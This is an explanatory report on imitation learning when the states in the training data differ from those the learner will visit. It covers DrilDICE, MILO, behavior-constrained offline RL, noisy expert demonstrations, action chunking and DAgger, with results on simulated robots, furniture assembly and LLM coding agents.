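The first test used Four Rooms, a grid of four connected rooms, with an expert that always takes the same action in a given cell. The learner was a simple linear model that couldn't copy the expert everywhere. Room 3 made up 8.9 percent of the expert's states, and the researchers resampled the data to raise its share to 40 percent. Scores are averages over 50 repetitions, on a scale from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the expert.

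| | BC | Worst case, no flow rule | Best case, flow rule | DrilDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 88.5 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Worst quarter of episodes | 55.3 | 55.5 | 76.8 | 80.2 |
| Error on the learner's own states | 13.9% | 11.8% | 9.6% | 8.5% |

BC chose the correct action in 26 of Room 3's 27 cells but was less accurate elsewhere. DrilDICE shifted training weight towards the cells where BC erred, and its largest gain was in the worst episodes.

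The "best case" column complicates the explanation. That method reverses the sign of the error, so it searches for the mix of states on which the learner does best. This should give no protection, yet the method scored almost as well. The scores may be close because every recorded action is the expert's, and every recorded next state follows from that action. If the data cover the expert's states, the expert's own distribution is the only one that satisfies the flow rule exactly, so a perfect solution would give the same weights in the best and worst cases. The scores differ because the linear model enforces the rule only approximately. A third method, which also uses the rule but stays as close as possible to the data, scored only 89.7.

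The shift was also mild. The other three rooms made up 91.1 percent of the expert's states and 60 percent of the resampled data, a coverage ratio of only about 1.5. When the researchers instead raised Room 1's share from 34.2 to 40 percent, the ratio was about 1.1, and DrilDICE still raised the score from 90.8 to 95.0. Much of its benefit therefore came from focusing a limited model on its mistakes, whether or not the mix of states had changed.

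**Simulated robots.** The second set of tests used D4RL's expert recordings of three simulated walking and running robots. In one series, the researchers split the states or actions into two groups and varied the proportion of each in the data. DrilDICE scored highest in 17 of 18 settings. When the data for walker2d, a two-legged walker, were resampled by state, BC scored 19 to 30 and DrilDICE scored 52 to 78.

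Another series kept steps from particular parts of each episode:

| Where the recorded steps concentrate | walker2d, BC | walker2d, DrilDICE | halfcheetah, BC | halfcheetah, DrilDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 29.0 | 81.2 | 33.7 | 44.2 |
| Early | 61.5 | 84.3 | 72.7 | 77.1 |
| Late | 8.1 | 48.2 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| Middle | 6.7 | 52.6 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

All the methods failed on the last two halfcheetah settings, with no score above 5.7. Missing states are a likely cause. In the "late" setting, a sampled step falls in the first tenth of an episode with probability 0.00001, so the 12,500 sampled steps would usually include none from that part. For that part, the learner had little more than the recorded starting steps and a complete trajectory the researchers had added to show how the robot gets up to speed. The weights did help on walker2d, even though its data lacked the same part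 of the episode.

In the first row, the steps are spread evenly over the expert's episodes, so their distribution is almost the same as that of the expert's states and there is hardly any mismatch to correct. DrilDICE still raised walker2d's score from 29.0 to 81.2. It also did better than other methods on small sets of complete expert trajectories. At least part of its advantage therefore comes from learning more from limited data.

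The results also depend on how the method turns e into a weight. Changing the distance used in the penalty lowers DrilDICE's walker2d score in the "middle" setting from 52.6 to 14.4. The robot experiments also treat every recorded state as a possible starting state. This is convenient, but it means the flow rule no longer identifies the expert's distribution exactly.

All these datasets contain resampled expert recordings. None contains states from a weaker policy that avoids part of the expert's route, and in Four Rooms the researchers added a sample of every cell so that none was missing. The tests therefore measure how well the methods handle states that appear in the wrong proportions, but provide little evidence about regions missing from the data.

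The novice's annotated clips also lack the state that follows the *expert's* action, which DrilDICE needs. The next frame of a clip follows the novice's action instead. The engineer could use the steps where the two actions agree, after adjusting for how often that happens, as in the first method of this section.

### A learned model of the environment

Even a bad driver's recordings show how a car responds to the wheel and brakes. MILO, the method proposed in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, uses the weaker policy's data for this purpose and takes the behavior to imitate from a small set of expert examples. It has three steps:

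1. Train several neural networks on β's recordings to predict the next state from the present state and action.
2. Define a penalty b(s, a) that is large where the networks disagree, which tends to happen where β supplied little data.
3. Train a policy inside the learned model, so that its states and actions resemble the expert's and it avoids places with a high penalty.

In the third step, an adversary chooses the cost function f that best separates the states the policy visits in the model from those the expert visits, and the policy then reduces the average of f + b over its simulated states. A BC term keeps its actions close to those in the expert's examples. Unlike a clone, a policy that drifts towards the verge in the model can practice recovering, by searching for actions that bring it back to states like the expert's, even though no expert example shows the correction.

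The theorem limits the expected extra cost to

8H² × σ̄ + 2H × √( log(2|F| / δ) / (2n) )

Here σ̄ is the model's average uncertainty over the expert's states and actions, capped at 1. F is the set of candidate cost functions, n is the number of expert examples, and the guarantee fails with probability at most 2δ. With 100 decisions, 1,000 cost functions, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, the second term is 4.6 out of 100. The first term is that small only if σ̄ is below about 0.00006, so the model must be very accurate along the expert's route.

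More recordings reduce σ̄ to zero only if they cover what the expert does. For finite sets of states and actions, this requirement is the single-policy coverage condition, and the first term shrinks in proportion to √(C/N) for N recorded transitions. The ratio C includes actions because a model has to learn what follows them. An instructor's label, such as "take the slip road", doesn't help with this because it doesn't show where the slip road leads.

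The condition can be weaker if the environment has a simple structure, such as when the next state is a linear function of known features. The theorem then compares the size of those features in the two datasets instead of the frequency of each state. If a car's response is proportional to its speed, recordings at 50 km/h can be enough for 100 km/h, as in the earlier example of following distance.

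The MILO experiments used five simulated robots, with a million recorded transitions per task from behavior policies that earned between 25 and 66 percent of the expert's return. They included so few expert examples that BC struggled, such as 100 state-action pairs for the humanoid. MILO beat both BC and ValueDICE on all five robots and came close to the expert on three. On the other two, the walker and the humanoid, it reached the expert's level once it had a full trajectory's worth of expert samples.

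They then replaced the behavior policy with worse ones. The scores below are fractions of the expert's return:

| Robot | Original behavior policy | About half its return | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

HalfCheetah's collapse and Ant's stability show that the behavior policy's return is a poor guide to whether its data are good enough. The researchers used return as a stand-in for coverage, which they didn't measure. A slow policy may pass through important states that a faster one misses.

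MILO is closer to this report's central case than DrilDICE's tests are, because its recordings come from a weaker policy. But it also needs examples from the expert's own states. With only the annotated clips, the engineer could still learn a model and simulate the clone's drive in it. The simulation might show the clone heading for the motorway, but the model would be unreliable on the motorway and couldn't supply the instructor's label.

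### Staying close to the behavior policy

The last approach avoids unfamiliar states by preventing the learner from acting very differently from β. Suppose that in every state the learner and the novice choose different actions with probability at most x. As in the proof of the H²ε bound, if they drive identical cars in identical traffic, the cars stay in the same state until the drivers first choose different actions. Each driver makes t − 1 choices before step t, so the cars are in different states at that step with probability at most (t − 1) × x.

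Averaged over an episode, the share of the learner's visits that can fall outside the novice's distribution is therefore at most

x × (H − 1) / 2

With 100 decisions and x = 0.001, this is about 5 percent. With x = 0.01, the formula gives 50 percent, and an exact calculation for independent differences gives 37 percent. Small differences at each decision can therefore add up over a long drive and lead the car onto different roads.

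The same argument limits what the learner can gain. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the two cars can earn different amounts at step t only if the drivers have differed by then. The learner's return is therefore at most

J(β) + x × H × (H + 1) / 2

For x = 0.001 and 100 decisions, the learner can beat the novice by at most about 5 out of 100. Staying close to the novice protects a policy that makes small improvements. But a strict limit on x would rule out raising the novice's use of the ring road from 10 percent to 100 percent, which requires x = 0.9 at that junction.

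Many offline methods replace the strict limit with a penalty. They train the policy to maximize

λ × Q(s, π̂(s)) − ( π̂(s) − a )²

where Q is the estimated value, a is the recorded action and λ sets how much value counts. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that for any finite λ, this keeps the policy suboptimal if the recorded action is suboptimal. The proof takes one step. At the best action, a small change has no first-order effect on Q, but the penalty still pulls towards the recorded action, so the policy can't settle at the best one.

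In the paper's test problem, the value is highest when both coordinates of the action are 0, but the recorded actions center on 2. For each coordinate, the policy maximizes −λ × π̂² − (π̂ − 2)², which gives π̂ = 2 / (1 + λ). This is 1 for λ = 1 and 0.2 for λ = 9, and it stays above 0 for any finite λ. Penalties based on the probabilities of actions have the same defect, because they leave some probability on every bad action that β takes.

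The theorem doesn't show that the loss is large, and a bigger λ reduces it. It also assumes one recorded action per state. If a novice oversteers left as often as right, the squared penalty pulls towards the average angle, which may be correct. If an instructor's label replaces a, the penalty pulls towards the target's action and does no such harm, so the loss comes from the novice's actions rather than the novice's states.

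Dropping the penalty would create another problem, because the value estimate is reliable only near recorded actions. The paper proves that the estimate's lowest achievable training error grows with the squared distance between the learner's actions and β's. The proposed method therefore keeps the penalty but changes the action it pulls the learner towards. When a slowly updated copy of the policy suggests an action that points more directly towards higher estimated value, that action replaces the recorded one. The penalty gets a low weight if the replacement's estimated value is unusual for that state.

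On the nine D4RL walking and running datasets, this raised the average score of TD3+BC from 75.3 to 87.7. Discarding bad recorded actions without replacing them gave 78.7, and replacing them without the weights gave 74.3, slightly worse than unmodified TD3+BC. Across the methods tested, the average gain was largest on recordings of a policy's training history, which contain the most bad actions, and smallest on datasets that include expert data. The replacements change only the labels, so the policy still trains on β's states.

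## Experiments that collect labels at additional states

Weights and penalties cannot supply the instructor's advice for a road that is missing from the clips. If she is still available, the engineer can ask her, but data collection first has to reach the states she will label. She could drive near her own route, the program could drive, or the two could take turns. Researchers have tried all three with robots and with language models.

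### Labels near the expert's path

The H²ε bound is of little use for steering angles and other continuous actions. ε is the rate of disagreement with the instructor, and a program that outputs a number almost never matches the instructor's number exactly, so ε is close to 1. Performance depends instead on the size of each error and whether the car's motion magnifies it.

Suppose x is the car's distance in metres from the middle of the lane, and the road slopes away on both sides, so an uncorrected car drifts 10 percent further out at every step. With a steering correction u, the next position is 1.1x + u. The instructor steers back by 0.6x, so the next position is 0.5x, half the previous distance.

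She starts in the middle and stays there, so every recording shows x = 0 and u = 0. A clone that always outputs 0.001 is within a millimetre of every label, but it never steers back. After 100 steps, its distance from the middle is

0.001 × (1.1¹⁰⁰ − 1) / 0.1 ≈ 138 metres

An instructor who made the same error at every step but corrected as usual would be 2 millimetres off. To stay within 10 centimetres, the clone would need an error below a thousandth of a millimetre. More recordings of perfect driving don't help, because they are consistent with every steering rule that gives 0 in the middle of the lane.

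*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) starts from a proof by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie about systems that are unstable without control. They showed that any method that learns only from the expert's recordings has a worst case in which its deviation when it controls the system exceeds its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon, even if the expert's corrections make every disturbance fade.

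Their remedy is to add random noise of size at most σ to each of the expert's actions before it takes effect, while recording the action the expert originally chose. In the example, the car might now stray to x = 0.1, where the label is −0.06. The clone can estimate from such pairs how hard to steer back. A rough estimate is enough, since any correction between 0.1x and 2.1x makes deviations shrink.

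Plain random noise works because a clone's errors and the nudges both affect the car through the steering. The nudges therefore push the car furthest in the directions where errors would grow most, and the recordings cover those directions best. If the instructor removed only 5 percent of a deviation per step instead of half, the same nudges would spread the car's positions almost three times as widely.

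Zhang and colleagues also collect some runs without noise. When the system isn't linear, noisy runs drift away from the expert's normal path, and a clone trained only on them can keep an error that more data doesn't remove. With half the runs clean, they prove that

squared deviation in use ≤ constant × H × (squared action error on the recordings) / σ²

Both squared quantities are summed over an episode, and the deviation, which covers states and actions, is capped at 1 per step. The exponential factor no longer appears. The theorem requires the dynamics, the expert and the learner to be smooth, and the expert's corrections to make disturbances fade. It also limits how large σ can be.

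This is an example of the third case from the first section. The behavior policy is the expert plus noise, so it drives slightly worse than the target, but the labels are the target's own. The states it visits make better training data than the states the target visits. The coverage ratio doesn't reflect this advantage, since it is 1, the best possible value, for the expert's own recordings and can be as high as 2 for the half-and-half mixture. The ratio leaves out the states just beside the target's, where a continuous controller also needs labels. Annotated clips of a clumsy novice could supply those labels too, but only on roads the novice uses.

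In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, cloning with added noise performed about as well as DAgger and DART, which shapes its noise to resemble the learner's errors. DAgger and DART collect data over several rounds and adapt to the learner, whereas Zhang and colleagues collected all their data at once. On a simulated humanoid, plain noise was more reliable than either method, partly because DAgger's learners sometimes produced poor runs. Larger noise helped, up to a limit. But cloning performed very badly when the noisy action was stored as the label at σ = 1, where the noise typically changed each motor command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1.

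A planner can provide guidance for states near its planned path without noise having to push the robot there. In *MPC-Net*, Carius, Farshidian and Hutter (2020) trained a four-legged robot using a planner with a model of the robot's dynamics. Each plan included an estimate of how future costs change near the planned path, so they could also sample training states there without replanning. The learner minimized these costs instead of copying the planner's actions, so the method isn't strictly BC.

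They also let the planner and the learner control the simulated robot jointly. The learner's share of control rose from zero to one during training, and the planner made a new plan from whatever state the robot reached. The final policy, trained on less than ten minutes of demonstration data, kept the real robot walking in two gaits.

### A learner that sees less than its expert

Labels at new states are less useful if the learner can't see what the expert's choice depends on. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *To Distill or Decide?* with a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. The expert read the exact state from the simulator, while the learner had to infer it from only the last three observations.

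BC was competitive on the walker but not on the dog or the humanoid. DAgger did best on all three. It also reached its final performance sooner than reinforcement learning from the same observations, even counting the time to train the expert.

Song and colleagues then varied the horizon from 50 to 450 decisions. They rescaled rewards so that every episode earned at most 1, and divided the shortfall by the learner's average error in predicting actions. BC's shortfall still grew strongly with the horizon, while DAgger's grew less. The horizon had made little difference when Foster and colleagues cloned experts on similar tasks with learners that could represent the expert. Song and colleagues infer that misspecification (no available policy can match the expert) may be a more fundamental cause of horizon dependence than having too few recordings.

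This inference is plausible, but it comes from comparing two papers with different tasks and training methods. Training two learners on the same recordings, one with the full state and one with three observations, would be a firmer test.

Their theory explains when such a learner can still succeed. Suppose each observation identifies the state with probability 1 − δ and may be misleading otherwise. If state transitions are deterministic, one clear observation helps identify all later states, so most of the confusion occurs in the first few steps. With returns scaled to a maximum of 1, a learner that makes full use of its history then loses only on the order of δ, regardless of the horizon.

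If the state changes at random, earlier observations may give no information about the current state, and the confusion returns at every step. In the worst case, the gap between the expert's behavior and the best imitation grows in proportion to δH until it reaches its maximum. With δ = 0.01 and 50 decisions, δH is 0.5.

Experiments with random noise in the motors fit this account. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger on the humanoid. Giving the learner more past observations sometimes helped reinforcement learning but didn't help DAgger. DAgger provides the expert's actions in states the learner visits, but those actions may still depend on information the learner can't observe.

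Changing which expert the learner copies can help. Song and colleagues trained several experts under different amounts of motor noise, then used DAgger to copy each one in an environment with noise of 0.2. The expert trained at 0.2 was not the best one to copy. Some experts trained with more noise had actions that were easier to predict from the observations, and their copies got higher reward, substantially higher on the humanoid and modestly higher on the dog. This is probably because such an expert acts similarly in similar states, so confusing those states does the learner less harm. The benefit disappeared when the environment had no motor noise.

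### Corrections in furniture assembly

Robots trained by BC often predict a block of actions and carry out several of them before taking a new observation, a practice called action chunking. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of its success to reduced error growth. A clone that reacts at every step can destabilize a robot arm even if a low-level controller already steadies it. They prove that, with such a controller, long enough blocks prevent this without added noise. On HalfCheetah, which lacks such a controller, chunking performed very badly.

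Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that blocks of actions help mainly because demonstrators rely on memory the learner lacks, and less because blocks limit growing errors. They tested both explanations on a simulated arm that picks up a table leg and screws it into a table top. The learner saw two frames, predicted 15 actions and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before looking again. If growing errors were the main reason blocks help, expert corrections in the learner's own states should make short blocks work best.

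The researchers used a variant of DAgger in which the expert takes over only after the learner has gone wrong. One person watched failed attempts and marked the step where each began to fail. A scripted expert then took over from that step to finish the task. The researchers started with 200 demonstrations and added 40 successful corrections in each of three rounds. They repeated this for five block lengths and two experts, so the annotator marked 50 failures per round and 1,500 in total. Each correction begins in a state the learner reached, but the expert reaches the later states while recovering.

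When the first expert, which chose its actions from what the learner could also see, provided the corrections, they made the best block length slightly shorter. The second expert paused and repeated movements according to a hidden count, much as people do, and its corrections did not noticeably change the best block length. The corrections did repair missed insertions and screwing errors, and overall success could still improve even when the best block length changed little.

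But the corrections didn't fix the failure in which robots kept lining up the leg without ever inserting it. Suppose an expert always waits ten steps and then moves. A learner that sees only two frames can't tell the third waiting step from the ninth, so the same view is usually labeled "wait" and once labeled "move". If the learner copies these proportions and waits with probability 0.9 at each step, about 4 percent of its pauses last more than 30 steps. New corrections from the same expert contain the same conflicting labels.

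Giving policies a longer memory addressed this problem more directly. With 1,000 demonstrations from the second expert, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four actions at a time succeeded 93.2 percent of the time, compared with 90.6 percent for the best two-frame policy. A real two-armed robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle succeeded in 18 of 20 trials when its policy saw eight frames and in at most 15 when it saw two.

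Error growth did matter when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations, even a learner copying the first expert did best with blocks of four actions, but this advantage disappeared with 200. Zeng and colleagues also tried adding noise, which raised success at some settings, lowered it at others, and did not clearly change the best block length. This was a poor test of the noise theorem because the expert had a hidden memory, which the theorem excludes. They tested the corrections, the larger datasets and the noise only on the furniture task.

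### Partial texts as states

Suppose a student language model has to add 17, 26 and 5, and begins by writing that 17 plus 26 is 44. The state is now the problem together with this wrong sum. A teacher model labels this state by supplying the next words, or a probability for each possible next token. The best continuation might point out the mistake, and the teacher's own flawless solutions would contain no examples of doing that.

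Each action adds to the text and removes nothing, so two texts that differ once never become the same state again. Covering a single state is therefore as hard as covering the whole sequence that leads to it. If a student gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 0.99, it reproduces a 100-token passage 37 percent of the time, but a 1,000-token passage only about once in 23,000 attempts. Exact coverage is infeasible for long answers, whichever model writes them. Training has to rely on similarities between texts, and the choice of which model writes them determines which mistakes and recoveries are in the student's training data.

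For an agent that uses tools, the state also includes what the tools returned. If a coding agent opens the wrong file, the contents of that file become part of every later state.

### Shared control for coding agents

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained coding agents in this setting. Each task was to fix a reported bug in a real software project. The agent searched files, edited code and submitted a patch, and automated tests checked whether the patch worked. The teacher model had 30 billion parameters, and the students had 4 billion and 8 billion.

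Training ran for five rounds of 512 attempts. As in the full DAgger algorithm, a random draw at each turn decided whether the teacher or the student acted, and the teacher supplied every label. The teacher controlled every turn in the first round, 80 percent of turns in the second and 60 percent from then on. DAgger's guarantee doesn't cover this schedule, because it requires the teacher's average share of turns to tend to zero.

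The table shows the percentage of 466 tasks that each student solved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair:

| Training | Who acted in the training runs | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the methods below | – | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| BC on the teacher's successful runs | Teacher | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | Student | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student begins, teacher finishes | Both | 24.5 | 27.3 |
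| DAgger with a draw at each turn | Both | 27.3 | 29.8 |

DAgger beat BC by about 20 tasks with the smaller student and about 30 with the larger. On 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, it led by 2 and 7 tasks, respectively.

Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's token probabilities were from the teacher's on texts the student had produced. With BC, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. This supports the explanation that BC leaves out the student's own states, because the divergence was measured on the student's texts rather than the teacher's.

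Other differences between the methods may also have contributed. BC kept only runs whose patches passed the tests, while DAgger kept any run with a valid submission, so DAgger could also learn from failed runs on hard tasks. But the amount of training data alone doesn't explain the gap. When Li and colleagues compared the methods on 100 of the test tasks, using equal numbers of training samples, DAgger rose to 26 percent, while BC peaked at 20 percent and then fell to 19.

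The mixture may have beaten states that came entirely from the student because a weak student's attempts often fail early, which leaves the teacher labeling runs that are unlikely to succeed. After about 3,000 samples, DAgger solved 20 percent of the 100 tasks, while on-policy distillation solved only 13 percent. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the states, because the two methods also use the labels differently. DAgger trains the student to reproduce the teacher's action, while on-policy distillation scores the words the student chose.

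### The student's text or the teacher's

Sriraman and colleagues, whose theorem on noisy experts supports labeling the student's own text, compared this more directly with using the teacher's text. In one experiment, small language models learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 while writing out the intermediate steps. With an almost perfect teacher, most methods worked, and models trained with BC on the teacher's text learned fastest.

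They then gave the teacher a 20 percent chance of making an error at each token and made every token after its first error random. Only about one in a thousand 31-token texts would contain no errors. BC learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher. Standard on-policy distillation, where the student samples its text at random, also learned nothing. A variant of on-policy distillation in which the student always writes its most probable token reached perfect accuracy.

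This suggests that labels on the student's text aren't always useful, because the noisy teacher's labels are good only while the text is still correct. A student that samples at random makes mistakes more often, and every label after its first mistake is meaningless. Always choosing the most probable token may keep the student longer in states where the teacher is worth copying.

The second experiment used school mathematics problems, with a 1-billion-parameter teacher and a 270-million-parameter student. At its normal setting, the teacher solved about 60 percent of the problems. Every method that used the student's text clearly beat BC, even though the teacher had no added noise. The two results fit Song and colleagues' explanation, since a much smaller student probably can't match its teacher, whereas the addition models came close to the realizable case. But the tasks also differ in many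 other ways. When the researchers made the teacher's choice of words so random that it solved no problems, the student learned something useful only with one version of the most-probable-token method.

### Whose states, and at what cost

None of these studies takes its training states from a separate weaker policy like the novice. The noisy expert comes closest, since it drives worse than the target and doesn't depend on the learner, but it follows the target's route throughout.

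| Study | Who reached the added states | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The expert, with noise | About level with DAgger on HalfCheetah |
| Carius and colleagues | Planner and learner together, plus states drawn near the path | A real robot walked in two gaits |
| Song and colleagues | The learner | DAgger beat BC clearly on two of three robots |
| Zeng and colleagues | The learner until it failed, then the expert | The best block length hardly changed |
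| Li and colleagues | Teacher and student in turn | 4.4 and 6.4 points above BC |
| Sriraman and colleagues | The student | A large gain with a noisy teacher, none in addition with a clean one |

The effort needed to collect additional labels depends mainly on who supplies them. In the coding experiment, BC and DAgger required nearly the same number of runs. DAgger collected 2,560, while BC trained on the 684 successes from the teacher's attempts at all 2,338 training tasks. The teacher also had to produce an action at every turn under both methods. DAgger additionally required the student's own turns and retraining between rounds, which seems a modest amount of extra work for a gain of 20 to 30 tasks out of 466.

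In on-policy distillation, the teacher only has to score the student's words, not write its own answers. But the engineer needs the teacher's token probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal. Li and colleagues' version of DAgger requires only the teacher's text.

Collecting labels takes much more work when people have to find the mistakes. Zeng and colleagues used a scripted expert to make the corrections, but someone still had to inspect 1,500 failures. They also had to collect separate corrections for each block length, because each policy failed differently. Recordings made with added noise don't depend on a particular learner, so an engineer can reuse them for the next one. But the expert has to tolerate being pushed off course while working, and Zhang and colleagues caution that uniform random noise may not suit robots doing very delicate work.
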